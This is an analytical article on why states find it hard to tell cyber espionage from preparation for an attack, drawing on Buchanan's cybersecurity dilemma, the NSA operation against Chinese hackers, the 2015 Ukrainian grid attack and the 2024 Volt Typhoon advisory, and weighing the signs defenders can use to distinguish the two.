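# Ambiguity between espionage and attack preparation in network intrusions

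## Why would a state break into a foreign network to defend itself?

A network intrusion is unauthorised entry into someone else's computer network, whatever its purpose. Governments break into each other's networks for several reasons. One is cyber espionage, which collects information and leaves the network undamaged and running. Another is attack preparation, which makes a later disruptive or destructive attack possible through work inside the network, such as mapping the machines, learning what they control and securing a way back in. A government may also break in to protect its own networks, for example by finding out what a foreign hacking unit plans to steal next. An official who finds such an intrusion in a government server will not find it labelled as defensive.

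Intruders often leave an implant, which is software that keeps access open, collects data or waits for an instruction to act. The ability to keep access over time is called persistence. Whoever finds the implant has to work out who put it there and on whose behalf, which is called attribution, and then guess what the intruder wanted. Even after a ministry establishes that a rival's intelligence service has been in its servers for a year, it may not know whether the service came to read its files, to guard the service's own systems or to prepare an attack.

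In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), Ben Buchanan describes how states might stumble into conflict because they can't tell whether an intruder is spying or preparing an attack. Critics accept much of his description of how hacking works but doubt that the consequences are as dangerous as he fears. The same problem could arise if a private AI developer followed a stolen copy of its model into a foreign government's network, because the government would have to judge the intruder's purpose.

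### The security dilemma

Buchanan's title adapts an older idea, the security dilemma. *Roundtable 10-6* (Nye, Kollars and colleagues, 2018), a set of scholarly reviews of the book, traces the idea to John Herz in the 1950s and Robert Jervis in the 1970s. Herz described a vicious circle in which groups without a common protector fear attack and gather power to escape that fear. Their power then frightens their neighbours, who prepare for the worst in turn.

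Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, put the idea in the form that later writers mostly use, which is that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. He contrasted this with life inside a country, where a householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours. Britain before the First World War needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy that strong could also raid another country's coast, stop its trade and cut off its colonies, whether or not Britain intended to.

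Jervis was interested in how states can end up in an arms race or a war even when all of them would gladly leave things as they are. This can happen because no authority enforces their promises, and a neighbour that is peaceful today may have a different government tomorrow. He also thought that vulnerability matters a great deal. A state that can survive a surprise attack can wait to see what an ambiguous move means, but one that might not survive has to treat the move as a threat.

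The security dilemma is more severe in some periods than in others, and Jervis explained the variation by two conditions. The first is the balance between offence and defence. Offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land than to protect one's own. If a unit of money buys more attack than defence, states race to arm. If striking first brings an advantage, a crisis can turn into a war that neither side wanted. Leaders' beliefs about this balance matter as much as the facts. In 1914 most of Europe's decision makers expected a short war that the attacker would win, and they mobilised accordingly, but trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage.

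The other condition is whether outsiders can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. If they can, a state can protect itself without alarming others, and a state that acquires the means of attack reveals this in time for others to respond. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga, who took part in the disarmament talks between the wars, thought the distinction hopeless because a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Jervis agreed that no simple definition exists but kept the distinction. He argued that a line of forts cannot be used to invade a neighbour, while mobile heavy artillery is most useful to a state that plans to break through such a line. He combined the two conditions to describe four possible worlds.

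| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive postures look the same** | "Doubly dangerous": peaceful states arm and behave like aggressors | The dilemma persists, but states may find levels of armament they can all live with |
| **Offensive and defensive postures look different** | No dilemma, though aggression remains possible; preparations for it give warning | "Doubly stable" |

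Jervis found no historical case that completely matches the worst of these worlds. He thought Europe before 1914 came close, but conceded that his theory does not easily explain why the same powers had not fought during a series of earlier crises.

Jervis wrote about forts, tanks and submarines, but his tests for a defensive weapon also apply to computer networks. He held that defence essentially means keeping the other side out of one's territory, and that a purely defensive weapon can do this without being able to enter theirs. A firewall, which filters the traffic that reaches a network, passes this test, but a defensive intrusion fails it because it operates inside the other side's machines. Jervis added that weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive, and an intrusion is seldom worth much if its target knows about it. By these standards, a foreign implant looks like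 an offensive weapon even when the people who planted it wanted only warning.

He also saw that a peaceful state might choose such means anyway, because when offence has a large enough advantage, relying on defensive forces alone costs too much. Buchanan thinks that governments see hacking this way. In Defense One's *Writing the Rules of Cyberwar*, a 2017 interview, he said that there is "nearly universal acknowledgement" of the attacker's advantage, including by President Obama, and worried that this belief could push states to strike early. Rebecca Slayton, one of the roundtable's reviewers, disputes that attackers have a general advantage and argues that the balance depends on which two adversaries are being compared.

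### Buchanan's argument

Buchanan argues that states trying to secure their own networks will sometimes break into other states' important networks and so "threaten—often unintentionally—the security of those other states, risking escalation and undermining stability". He calls this the cybersecurity dilemma, and his argument for it has three steps.

In a summary of the book for the Council on Foreign Relations, Buchanan contrasts hacking with older forms of conflict, in which a state developed its weapons at home and sent them abroad when it needed them. A missile crew prepares on its own soil, where the other side need never come across the preparations. But a hacker who wants to do serious damage to one chosen system usually has to get into it well beforehand, study it, and sometimes rehearse on a replica. The finished tool is hard to use against anything else. Buchanan told Defense One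 that Stuxnet, the sabotage of Iranian nuclear facilities that reports ascribe to the United States and Israel, followed months if not years of reconnaissance in Iranian networks.

A government that only wants the option to attack therefore has the same reason to break in early as one that has decided to attack. Buchanan's example is Nitro Zeus, a reported American plan for cyberattacks on Iran if the nuclear negotiations failed. *The Security Dilemma of Cyberspace* (Kello, 2017), a review of Buchanan's book, recounts how American hackers targeted the Fordo nuclear site and also penetrated Iran's financial, transport and air defence systems while the negotiations were still under way. The United States never carried out the plan. But if Iranian engineers had found the access, they would have seen the groundwork for an attack on much of their country's infrastructure, and nothing on the machines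 would have shown that it was a contingency.

Buchanan argues that breaking into an attacker's network can help a state defend itself, because a defender who watches only its own network sees an attack only when it arrives. If the defender has found the servers from which the attacker directs operations, it can block traffic to and from them. With copies of the attacker's malicious code, it can write tailored indicators of compromise, the traces that security software searches for. It may learn which targets come next and strengthen them. It may even find a zero-day vulnerability, a flaw unknown to the software's maker, in time to warn the maker before anyone exploits it. Such knowledge is valuable because cyber capabilities depend on secrecy. Michael Daniel, then the White House's cybersecurity coordinator, remarked that a cyber capability is "very easy to defend against" once the defender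 knows much about it.

Buchanan argues that the United States probably needs defensive intrusions less than other states do, in reply to the objection that only a few very capable states could carry them out. Its partnerships with telecommunications companies let it watch traffic on the internet's core routers and switches without entering anybody's network, and its ally Canada runs more than 200 sensors around the world for a similar purpose. A state without that view has to get its warning from closer to the adversary's networks. Passive collection can also provide some knowledge of other states' cyber capabilities, which qualifies Kello's claim that states can assess these only by deep and persistent insertion into foreign systems. The pressure to intrude is therefore stronger for states that lack the means for passive collection.

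Buchanan writes that corporations and non-profits that suffer a breach may not lawfully hack back, but governments can. He adds that governments can even hack first, searching the networks of possible adversaries for operations that are still being planned.

The last step in Buchanan's argument is that any intrusion into an important network is threatening to the state that finds it, whatever the reason for it. Some intrusions have had physical effects, as with Stuxnet and the 2015 blackout in Ukraine, and others have stolen government secrets. Even an intruder who enters a network for defence could later decide to do damage. As evidence, Buchanan cites fairly crude attacks that wiped data at the oil company Aramco, at Sony and at the Sands casino company, each of which, he writes, required no more access than a defensive intrusion would. An intruder could also do damage by accident. Buchanan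 told Defense One of Snowden's claim that a spying operation that went wrong caused an internet outage in Syria in 2012, but added that it is hard to know whether the story is true.

A target in this position might conclude that an attack is coming, perhaps soon, and escalate or try to strike first. It might just as easily decide that it has found a contingency plan and need not worry. According to Buchanan, the choice depends on how much the target trusts the intruding state, how critical the network is, and how threatening the target's leaders consider intrusions in general. Kello adds that in older rivalries each side could usually count the other's weapons even when it doubted the other's intentions, but a state that finds an implant tends to know neither the intruder's weapons nor its intentions.

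Buchanan writes that defensive intrusions are intelligence efforts and that all states know that all states spy, so states might tolerate many of the intrusions they discover. Stationing troops in a rival's territory to spot an attack in the making could also improve a state's defences, but everyone would rightly call that an invasion. He doubts that the tolerance extends to spying that is especially threatening or could directly enable an attack. The Belfer Center, the Harvard institute where he worked, describes the result he has in mind: two states that wish each other no harm, but do not trust each other, will often find it prudent to break into each other's systems.

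### How the NSA followed Chinese hackers home

The main evidence for defensive intrusion comes from the files that Edward Snowden, a former contractor of the US National Security Agency (NSA), took in 2013. The NSA collects signals intelligence and also defends government networks. On 17 January 2015, the German magazine Der Spiegel released hundreds of pages of documents on the agency's network operations, according to a timeline by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2015).

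In the mid-2000s the NSA adopted the code name BYZANTINE HADES for Chinese intrusions into American networks. The Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site that reported on the slides, counted twelve subgroups under that name. One of them, BYZANTINE CANDOR, focused on the Defense Department, commercial oil deals and current geopolitical events. According to the same report, the NSA estimated that Chinese hackers had in all made more than 500 significant intrusions into Defense Department systems, compromised at least 600,000 user accounts and caused more than $100 million in costs. It also estimated that they had stolen about 50 terabytes of data, including radar and engine designs for the F-35 fighter. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the accusations groundless.

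In Buchanan's account, analysts at the NSA's Threat Operations Center were defending networks against BYZANTINE CANDOR and wanted to know more about the people behind it. They asked Tailored Access Operations, the NSA unit that breaks into foreign networks, for "actionable intelligence". The unit first got into midpoints, the intermediate computers through which the Chinese operators worked, and watched them from there. It then penetrated five of the computers from which the operators launched their intrusions.

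The Free Beacon's account instead dates the entry to late October 2009 and mentions a single "virtual machine", a computer simulated in software, which it links to the Third Department of the Chinese army's General Staff, China's counterpart to the NSA. The two accounts may well describe the same operation at different moments. In both, American hackers got into computers used by the people who had been stealing from American networks.

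The information the NSA found there was directly useful. The material on future targets included biographies of senior White House officials and information on government employees and on staff of defence contractors with security clearances. The NSA also obtained the source code of the intruders' tools, including new ones, and learned which exploits (techniques for taking advantage of software flaws) they were using. According to Buchanan's summary, the access also yielded data on past victims and on the operators themselves.

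The NSA could pass such knowledge to network defenders and feed it into an automated system on the networks it protects. That system can block hostile traffic, slow it down or send back unexpected replies. It can also let an intrusion appear to succeed while keeping it away from its target. By 2011 the NSA was using it against 28 major categories of threat. In one success recorded in the agency's files, defenders anticipated and stopped a BYZANTINE HADES attempt on four senior military leaders, including the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Buchanan infers that intelligence of this kind was enough to guide and improve American defences, though he does not claim that the five computers supplied the warning in this case. His inference is reasonable, but it rests on the agency's internal account of its own achievements.

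A Chinese security officer who discovered the intrusion would find foreign software running on five machines that belong to a sensitive hacking operation, and somebody copying target lists and source code. The officer might trace the intrusion to Tailored Access Operations, but that wouldn't show it was defensive, since the unit also breaks into networks for the NSA's other purposes. The clearest sign of a defensive purpose was the request from the Threat Operations Center, which was in a classified American file. Everything visible on the machines would also fit an American plan to reuse the Chinese tools, or to disable the Chinese hacking unit on the first day of a conflict. If Buchanan is right about the wiping attacks, the NSA already had all the access it needed to erase the five computers.

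Suspicion would not have been foolish, either. The NSA used the term "Fourth Party Collection" for letting other intelligence services steal information and then tapping what they took, according to the EFF's timeline, which draws on Der Spiegel's coverage. A computer full of stolen files is an attractive place to do this. The same access could serve both defence and ordinary espionage, and the NSA's own officers might have struggled to separate the two. Buchanan calls the operation "genuinely defensive", which describes the motive of the analysts who asked for it, but the agency could also have used the access for other purposes.

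The operation is good evidence that states break into foreign networks to protect their own and that they gain by it, but it provides no evidence that such an intrusion has ever led its target to a dangerous mistake. Buchanan raises the Chinese reaction only as a hypothetical; he told Defense One that "one wonders what they would think about it".

The American intrusion is also the closest precedent among states for a victim breaking into the networks of those who stole from it. The likeness is only partial, because the Americans went in to detect future thefts, and neither account describes an attempt to recover or destroy what the Chinese had already taken. As a government, they also had the authority to spy and the means to answer for the consequences.

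### Likeness and danger

Buchanan's argument combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that an intrusion for espionage, including defensive espionage, looks to its target like preparation for an attack. The second is that this resemblance makes conflict between states more likely. Jon Lindsay, in his review for Nye and colleagues, assesses the two separately. He finds Buchanan convincing on how intrusions work, and notes that the problem predates computers, since a human agent can be a spy one day and a saboteur the next. But he calls it "a logical leap" to go from there to a downward spiral between states.

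Either claim could be true without the other. A government might be unable to tell a spy from a saboteur and still do nothing worse than throw the intruder out and complain. Another might correctly identify an intrusion as preparation for an attack and escalate for that reason. The tools, the access and the traces left on a machine determine whether the intrusions look alike, but the danger of that likeness depends on what leaders do when their technicians cannot give them an answer.

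## Why does spying look like preparation for an attack?

An intruder who wants to copy a network's files does much the same work, most of the time, as one who wants to be able to shut the network down later. Buchanan and Cunningham (2020) write that intrusions for the two purposes are "often indistinguishable to the network's operator" in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*, an article on how a crisis between the United States and China might escalate. This is partly because both kinds of intruder need the same things from the network, and partly because an attacker usually has to prepare in peacetime, when spies are also at work.

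### The stages of an intrusion

| Stage | What a spy gets from it | What someone preparing an attack gets from it |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | A foothold on one computer | The same |
| Learning the network | Where the wanted information is | Which machines matter, and how they work |
| Gaining privileges | Permission to read other people's files | Permission to change settings or stop machines |
| Keeping access | A steady supply of new information | The ability to act when the order comes |
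| Final act | Copying data, unnoticed if possible | Disruption or destruction |

Buchanan and Cunningham cite a text from the People's Liberation Army (PLA) that describes preparing an attack as getting in, moving across the network, obtaining an administrator's privileges and maintaining access. An intruder can do the same things at each of these stages whether the aim is to spy or to attack. Only the stage that follows has to look different, and by then the defender has lost either the data or the machines.

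The best-documented example is from Ukraine, where intruders cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity companies for several hours on 23 December 2015. Ukrainian officials blamed Russia's security services. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) reconstructs how the intruders worked. It is a joint study by SANS, a security training institute, and E-ISAC, the body through which North American power companies share warnings. Assante and Lee, two of its three authors, had already divided attacks on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment, into two stages in *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* (2015).

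In Ukraine, the first stage began with deceptive emails to office staff. The intruders appear to have gained access more than six months before the blackout. They collected the login details of legitimate users, moved through the office networks and found the connections from there to the computers that run the grid. In Assante and Lee's framework, an intruder at this point has completed a breach but has not yet attacked the control system. Process Online's *The control system kill chain*, a summary of the framework for engineers, describes the first stage as the espionage step.

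In the second stage, the intruders prepared the attack. They learned to operate three different control systems, one for each company, through the kind of screens that the companies' staff used. They also wrote software to disable the devices that carry commands to the substations. SANS and E-ISAC are highly confident that the intruders tested their tools beforehand, probably on their own equipment. On the day of the attack, the intruders locked the operators out, took at least 27 substations offline and used the disabling software to slow the repair.

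Spying and attack preparation diverge during this second stage. A spy might want to know how a grid works but has no use for software that only breaks a substation's equipment. Defenders seldom see such software in time, though, because attackers usually develop it on their own networks. In Ukraine, it arrived during the attack. An engineer who had discovered the intruders in September would probably have found stolen passwords, unfamiliar logins and signs that somebody was exploring the network, all of which would have been equally consistent with spying.

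The two kinds of intruder also have different goals. SANS Institute's *What will your attack look like* quotes Assante as saying that espionage groups want to stay in a system and siphon off data, while another type of actor wants only enough persistence to reach its goal and plans from the start to reveal itself. This difference does little to help a defender who finds the intruder months before that, when both types are still trying to stay hidden.

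### The Pentagon's definition

The American military carries out both kinds of intrusion and has had to define the difference. In 2010 General James Cartwright, then Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave the armed services a new lexicon in *Joint Terminology for Cyberspace Operations*. He complained that the existing terms were too broad, since "computer network attack" could describe anything from corrupting a database to destroying an electrical power grid.

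The lexicon's name for attack preparation is "cyber operational preparation of the environment". Cartwright defined it as "non-intelligence enabling functions within cyberspace conducted to plan and prepare" for possible later military operations. The work includes identifying data, system and network configurations, or physical structures connected to the network, to find vulnerabilities. It also includes securing "future access and/or control" for use once hostilities begin.

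Spies also do nearly everything on this list, including mapping networks, looking for weaknesses and securing a way back in. The word "non-intelligence" distinguishes attack preparation from spying, but it describes the purpose of the work, which a defender can't observe on a machine.

The rest of Cartwright's lexicon has the same difficulty. American officers had used one term, "computer network exploitation", for much of what hackers do inside foreign networks. Under Cartwright's scheme, that term still applies to work whose only aim is to collect foreign intelligence. Work that enables a later military operation is called operational preparation of the environment, and mapping a network in support of a specific planned operation has a third name. An American hacker exploring a foreign network could therefore be doing any of these, and a foreign technician could not tell which without seeing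 the hacker's orders.

Whether an intrusion is labelled espionage or an attack matters because governments treat the two differently. Brown (2015), in *Cyber Espionage or Cyber Attack*, writes that states outlaw espionage at home but generally tolerate it as part of international relations, and that international law does not address it. He adds that this tolerance may be changing now that the internet is so much a part of everyday life.

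Cartwright's entry on hostile intent shows how much can depend on the classification. He allows American forces to infer hostile intent from an activity's technical attributes before it has done any harm, if it could disrupt or destroy critical systems "at the will of an adversary". His examples are a logic bomb, which is code that does damage when a set condition is met, and "sleeper" malware. The older military definition that he quotes beneath the entry gives a right to use proportional force against hostile intent, but it requires evidence that an attack is imminent, which a dormant implant hardly provides.

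Cartwright's wording, read broadly, could also cover a spy's implant, since an intruder with administrator privileges can delete files at will. A usage note limits the term to targeted efforts to harm American systems. That would exclude the implant, but only if the Americans already knew that the intruder was a spy.

### Why preparation starts so early

Buchanan and Cunningham argue that destruction is not easy even once an intruder is inside. The attacker's understanding of the network affects how much damage an attack does, how long the damage lasts and whether it spreads to systems the attacker meant to spare. The attacker also has to predict how the defenders will respond. Most of this knowledge is available only from within the target.

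Stuxnet shows how spying can prepare for an attack. The security firm Kaspersky found evidence that other code came before the attack code and enabled substantial spying on Iranian targets. The attackers used what they learned to write code that manipulated Iran's nuclear centrifuges in such specific ways that it could not have been used against North Korean ones. An Iranian technician who found the earlier code would have been right to call it a spying tool, because it collected information, but the danger came from what somebody elsewhere was building with that information.

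When Buchanan and Cunningham wrote, the Ukrainian blackouts of 2015 and 2016 were the only publicly known cases of a cyberattack cutting power to hundreds of thousands of people. They quote SANS and E-ISAC, which judged that the 2015 attackers' strongest capability was long-term reconnaissance, rather than their tools or expertise. In 2015 the attackers opened the breakers manually over remote connections. The 2016 attackers used malicious code customised for Ukrainian control systems, which allowed more automated attacks on a larger scale. To write that code, they had to understand the systems well enough to automate their operation.

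Less delicate operations also took time. According to Buchanan and Cunningham, Iranian hackers spent months inside the networks of the Sands casino company and Aramco before they attacked, and North Korean hackers did the same at Sony. Russian hackers prepared in a similar way for NotPetya, a destructive attack that reportedly caused more than $10 billion in damage.

American and Chinese planners both knew that preparing a cyber attack takes a long time. In 2012 President Obama signed a secret directive on cyber operations, which Snowden later leaked. It acknowledges that offensive capabilities may take "considerable time and effort" to develop if agencies have not already gained access to a target or built tools for it. It orders agencies to identify targets of national importance and to establish and maintain the means of attacking them. A 2015 Chinese book by authors from PLA research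 and teaching institutions says that attacks with significant effects also depend on ample earlier preparation: "it is not a decision that one makes as the situation requires". Buchanan and Cunningham conclude that a state that starts preparing only after a crisis breaks out is almost certainly too late.

Fischerkeller, Goldman and Harknett (2025), in *Setting the Stage*, call early preparation of this kind "contingency campaigning", meaning sustained peacetime activity that brings no immediate gain but creates favourable conditions for a later crisis or conflict. Their main example is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that has broken into infrastructure the United States would rely on to defend Taiwan. They see the intrusions as a clear attempt to put the United States at a disadvantage in a conflict over Taiwan, because the group could use them to delay or prevent an American mobilisation.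 This is pre-positioning, which means keeping access to a network in order to disrupt it later. They recommend that the United States campaign similarly against China.

An intruder who has prepared an attack may stay in a network indefinitely without launching it if no conflict comes. Years without an attack therefore don't show that the intruder is only spying.

### Access that changes its purpose

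An intruder who is only spying may later be ordered to use the same access for an attack. This problem of conversion would remain even if investigators could establish the intruder's present purpose beyond doubt. An informant might correctly report that a foreign service wants only diplomatic correspondence, for example, but the report would go out of date as soon as the service received new orders.

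Buchanan and Cunningham describe two ways that spying can turn into an attack or preparation for one. An operation that began by collecting general intelligence may shift to collecting what a specific attack would require. Or the intruder may use existing access to wipe important files, without any further preparation. The target may not see a sign beforehand in either case.

The operation behind the 2015 blackout in Ukraine may have begun as espionage and turned into an attack only later. Buchanan and Cunningham write that there is "some evidence to suggest" this, citing a report by the journalist Kim Zetter. SANS and E-ISAC judge an opportunistic attack very unlikely, because the attackers coordinated their strikes closely and the three companies' unusually automated grids made them attractive targets. But that judgement concerns the final plan and leaves open why the attackers first broke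 in. Their deceptive emails were part of a wider campaign against many organisations in Ukraine, which fits a broad search for information that happened to turn up three promising targets, but fits a hunt for targets from the start equally well. On the public evidence, the change of purpose is plausible but unproven.

The same study shows why a defender might miss such a change. The attackers caused the outage by operating the companies' control systems directly, and the study stresses that no piece of malware caused it on its own. Someone who can use an operator's workstation can study the grid or switch part of it off, and technicians who find an intruder logged in can't tell which the intruder will do.

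The 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, from China's Academy of Military Science, states that switching from surveillance to attack takes no more than pressing a key or starting a sequence of commands. Xi Jinping described the defender's problem in a 2016 speech, warning that a security risk can stay hidden in a network for years, leaving the owner unable to tell whether the intruder was friendly or hostile, or what the intruder had done.

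The claim about pressing a key is true of wiping a server that the intruder already controls, but much less true of causing a blackout or another Stuxnet. An intruder who has so far read only office mail would need months of further work inside the network, by Buchanan and Cunningham's account of how such attacks come about. That work wouldn't necessarily make the preparation easier to detect, because it would look like more spying. How quickly an intruder could do serious harm depends on which machines they have already reached and understood.

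*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) notes that an attacker may not have decided whether to spy or attack, and may prefer to keep both options. In that case, the defender could not tell whether an attack was coming even with a complete record of the intruder's orders from its government.

### Alike, but how alike?

*The Science of Military Strategy* calls the technical principles of cyber surveillance and cyber attack "essentially identical". According to another Chinese military text, however, preparing an attack requires deeper reconnaissance than espionage does, more detailed information about the target and far greater secrecy. The texts suggest that the two activities use similar methods but differ in degree, at least in the effort required. To use that difference, a defender would need some idea of how thorough an ordinary spy would have been, and greater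 secrecy leaves less evidence to compare.

Buchanan and Cunningham's phrase is more careful because it includes "often" and describes how things look to the network's operator. An intelligence service with sources inside the intruder's government may know things that examining the machines could not reveal. The machines may also contain hints, such as what kind of network the intruder chose, although Buchanan and Cunningham consider none of these signs foolproof.

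Some attacks need no preparation inside the target. In a denial-of-service attack, the attacker floods a website or other service with traffic from outside until it stops responding. Iranian hackers did this to American banks in 2012. Nobody would mistake such a flood for espionage, since it collects no information and the target notices it at once. It also tends to do little lasting harm, and Buchanan and Cunningham consider such attacks notable mainly for their weakness. The likeness between spying and attack preparation is therefore strongest in operations that could seriously damage a chosen target, which is also where it matters most.

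Lohn thinks the distinction between espionage and attack preparation may matter less technically than strategically or diplomatically, because defenders have to repel spies and saboteurs alike. An engineer can block the intruder's way in without knowing what the intruder wanted, but ministers still have to decide whether to complain, retaliate or put forces on alert.

### If AI makes intrusions faster

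Intruders start preparing early because preparation is slow, so faster intrusions could change the pattern. Lohn considers this possibility in his review of how AI may affect cyber conflict. He examines 48 propositions that Jason Healey, Divyam Nandrajog and Robert Jervis collected about the character of that conflict. One is that attack is a "lesser included case of espionage", which roughly means that access good enough for spying is usually good enough for doing harm.

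Lohn argues that if AI cuts the hours or days that an intrusion takes, states will have less need to place destructive capabilities in foreign networks under the guise of espionage, because they could break in when they wanted to attack. He also expects less "use it or lose it" pressure, the temptation to strike before the other side discovers and closes the access. Attackers would then have less reason to make preparations that might alarm the other side during a crisis.

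Espionage would not decline in the same way, because its value comes from continuous access to the network. Lohn expects the benefits of persistent spying to stay the same or grow, and most spying campaigns to remain easy to convert into destructive ones. If he is right, an implant that a defender finds in peacetime will be more likely to belong to a spy than it is today. But this would reassure the defender less, because the spy's employers could use the access for an attack more quickly than before.

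Faster attacks would also shorten the warning. Defenders now sometimes learn of a coming attack by finding its preparations, such as planted malware or signs of reconnaissance. If AI compresses that work into a short period, a clean network will be weaker evidence that no attack is coming. Lohn points out that political tension and troop movements would still give some warning, because AI is unlikely to speed these up as much.

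Lohn describes his assessments as preliminary and uncertain, and the argument about early preparation depends on attackers trusting AI to get them in quickly and reliably, which they may not. Lohn also thinks AI could help defenders find and repair flaws faster, and a military planner who expected to lose a way in might still want to secure access years ahead. Software also can't speed up all of the preparation. The attackers in Ukraine probably tested their tools on real equipment, which someone first had to identify and obtain.

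## What signs help a defender tell them apart?

A defender can often see which machines an intruder entered, what they copied and where they went next, but cannot read their orders. A trace helps distinguish spies from saboteurs only if one group leaves it more often than the other. Stolen passwords are weak evidence because both groups need them, while a stolen wiring diagram for a water pump is stronger evidence of sabotage because few spies would want one.

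Buchanan and Cunningham discuss several signs in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*, and American investigators have relied on other signs in their work on the Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon.

### The signs one by one

The defender usually learns first what kind of system the intruder has entered. Buchanan and Cunningham think that intruders are more likely to enter industrial control systems to prepare an attack than to gather intelligence. A small town's water company has few secrets compared with a foreign ministry's mail server. But a spy might still enter the water company, perhaps to use its computers as a relay to reach a better target, or to learn how a nearby military base gets its water.

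Some spies also search for vulnerable machines on such a large scale that they may end up inside a utility without caring what the company does. CyberScoop's August 2026 article *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies* describes QTFY, a group that had targeted utilities, telecoms companies and hospitals as well as NASA and the Federal Reserve. On one day in 2024, its scanning tool processed more than two million tasks.

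Another sign is whether the intruder takes data. Spies break in to collect information, so an intruder who stays for months and copies only passwords looks more like someone keeping access for later. But attackers need information too, so what was stolen matters more than how much. Contracts and diplomatic mail suggest espionage, while plans of a substation's switchgear suggest preparation for sabotage. An intelligence service may still want those plans to judge how robust a rival's grid is, without intending to attack it. An intruder who seems to have taken nothing may have deleted the records of the copying.

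Movement towards operational technology, the systems that run equipment such as pumps, points to attack preparation. Most spies want mail, contracts and personnel files, which are in the office network, and going further takes effort and risks discovery. However, some companies separate the two networks badly. If the same accounts work in both, an intruder who steals an administrator's office password also gains access to the plant, even without seeking it. Using that access is therefore stronger evidence of attack preparation than merely having it, though a spy who steals industrial secrets might also use it to learn how a factory runs its process.

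An intruder who briefly opens one circuit breaker learns whether a larger attack would work. Buchanan and Cunningham list small tests like this among the possible signs of attack preparation. They are probably the most telling sign, because a spy gains nothing from a disruption that might expose the intrusion. But they may be rare, since attackers can test their tools on their own equipment, as the attackers in Ukraine probably did. Small faults can also have ordinary causes, such as worn equipment or a spy's badly written software. In one intrusion, Volt Typhoon forced a program to stop, and American investigators do not know what the program did. A defender who finds a single act like this can't tell whether the intruder was testing an attack or removing traces of the intrusion.

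Forensic work can sometimes show when the intruder entered. If the entry came during or just before a crisis, Buchanan and Cunningham write, the intruder may intend to use the access to influence the crisis. But spying also increases during a crisis, because governments need information most urgently then. The date of discovery is less useful than the date of entry, because defenders search harder during a crisis and find old intrusions. Entry long before a crisis isn't reassuring either, because serious attacks take a long time to prepare.

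Changes in the traffic between an implant and its operators are also ambiguous. An increase might mean that the operators are loading tools or sending instructions for an attack, but it might equally mean that a spy has found a useful folder and is copying it. Buchanan and Cunningham add that an attack could come without any increase. Defenders can also only watch for this sign if there is an implant, and Volt Typhoon mostly does without one. It relies on stolen passwords and on programs already installed on the victim's computers, an approach security specialists call "living off the land".

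Stealth is the hardest sign to interpret, and on its own it is weak evidence for either purpose. Buchanan and Cunningham suggest that an easily discovered intrusion may come from someone who planned to attack at once and did not take the time to hide. The Chinese military text that calls for greater secrecy in attack preparation than in espionage implies the opposite. Both could be right about different attacks, because access for a war that may be ten years away has to stay hidden, while access for an attack next week does not. Spies also range from careless to very patient.

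### The February 2024 advisory on Volt Typhoon

The main official account of the group is the advisory *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the NSA and the FBI issued it on 7 February 2024 with agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The three American agencies based their assessment on what they had seen while helping organisations that the group had broken into.

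The agencies confirmed intrusions mainly in the communications, energy, transport, and water and wastewater sectors. The victims were on the American mainland and outside it, including on the Pacific island of Guam. Some were small organisations with limited security that provide critical services to larger ones or to important places. In some networks, the agencies found signs that the hackers had kept access for at least five years.

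The agencies judged "with high confidence" that Volt Typhoon was pre-positioning itself in office networks so that it could move to operational technology and disrupt it. They wrote that its choice of targets and its behaviour were "not consistent with traditional cyber espionage or intelligence gathering operations". Their reasons match several of the signs above, starting with the choice of targets.

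The agencies also noted that once the hackers had working accounts, they mostly did little beyond exploring the network. This suggested to the agencies that the group wanted lasting access but had no immediate use for it. The group returned to the same organisations over several years to check its access and sometimes to improve it. In one case it probably copied the central file of account names and scrambled passwords from three servers over four years. In another it took the file twice in nine months. Because passwords change, an intruder who wants to be able to return in a crisis needs current ones.

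The group collected an unusual set of files from one victim's file server, diagrams and documents about control systems, relays and switchgear, and probably sent them out of the network. The agencies concluded that the group "primarily collects information that would facilitate follow-on actions with physical impacts".

The advisory's most detailed case is a water utility, where the hackers logged in with an administrator's credentials and moved through the network over nine months. They reached a server next to the operational technology and listed the connections saved in a program that staff used to log in to other machines. Those connections potentially led to water treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation. The agencies thought the group had probably chosen this server for its position. At other victims, the hackers tried the default passwords that manufacturers set on control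 equipment. In one confirmed case, they moved into a control system and could have entered another. The hackers were testing whether they could log in, so none of this counts as a test of a small effect.

Espionage could also explain each of these signs. A spy might stay quiet while waiting for a victim to become interesting, and a spy also needs current passwords. The advisory is also somewhat inconsistent, since the agencies cite industry reports that the group does not take data out of the networks it explores, but then say it probably does. Both accounts could be right if the group took mainly what would help it return or operate the equipment. The judgement is persuasive because the signs occurred together. A spy would be unlikely to spend years in water and power companies, leave their business files mostly alone, take passwords and plans of switchgear, and work steadily towards the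 controls.

CISA's web page *People's Republic of China Cyber Threat* quotes a 2024 American intelligence assessment that China would consider aggressive cyber operations against American infrastructure and military assets if it believed a major conflict was imminent. The aim would be to hamper American government decisions, cause panic and interfere with the deployment of American forces. This motive would explain why an intruder might spend years in a small utility's network. But the assessment is a judgment about Chinese strategy and adds no further evidence from the victims' machines.

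### Neuberger's call for a clearer line

Anne Neuberger, then the White House's senior cyber security official, discussed the group at a conference in Munich a week after the advisory appeared. Temple-Raston (2024), in *Defining espionage vs. pre-positioning for attacks is key to battling state actors*, quotes her as saying, "We know it is not for espionage purposes". She reasoned that water systems and civilian airports have "very little intelligence value". She wanted America's partners to distinguish espionage from pre-positioning for an attack, and to work on putting rules in place.

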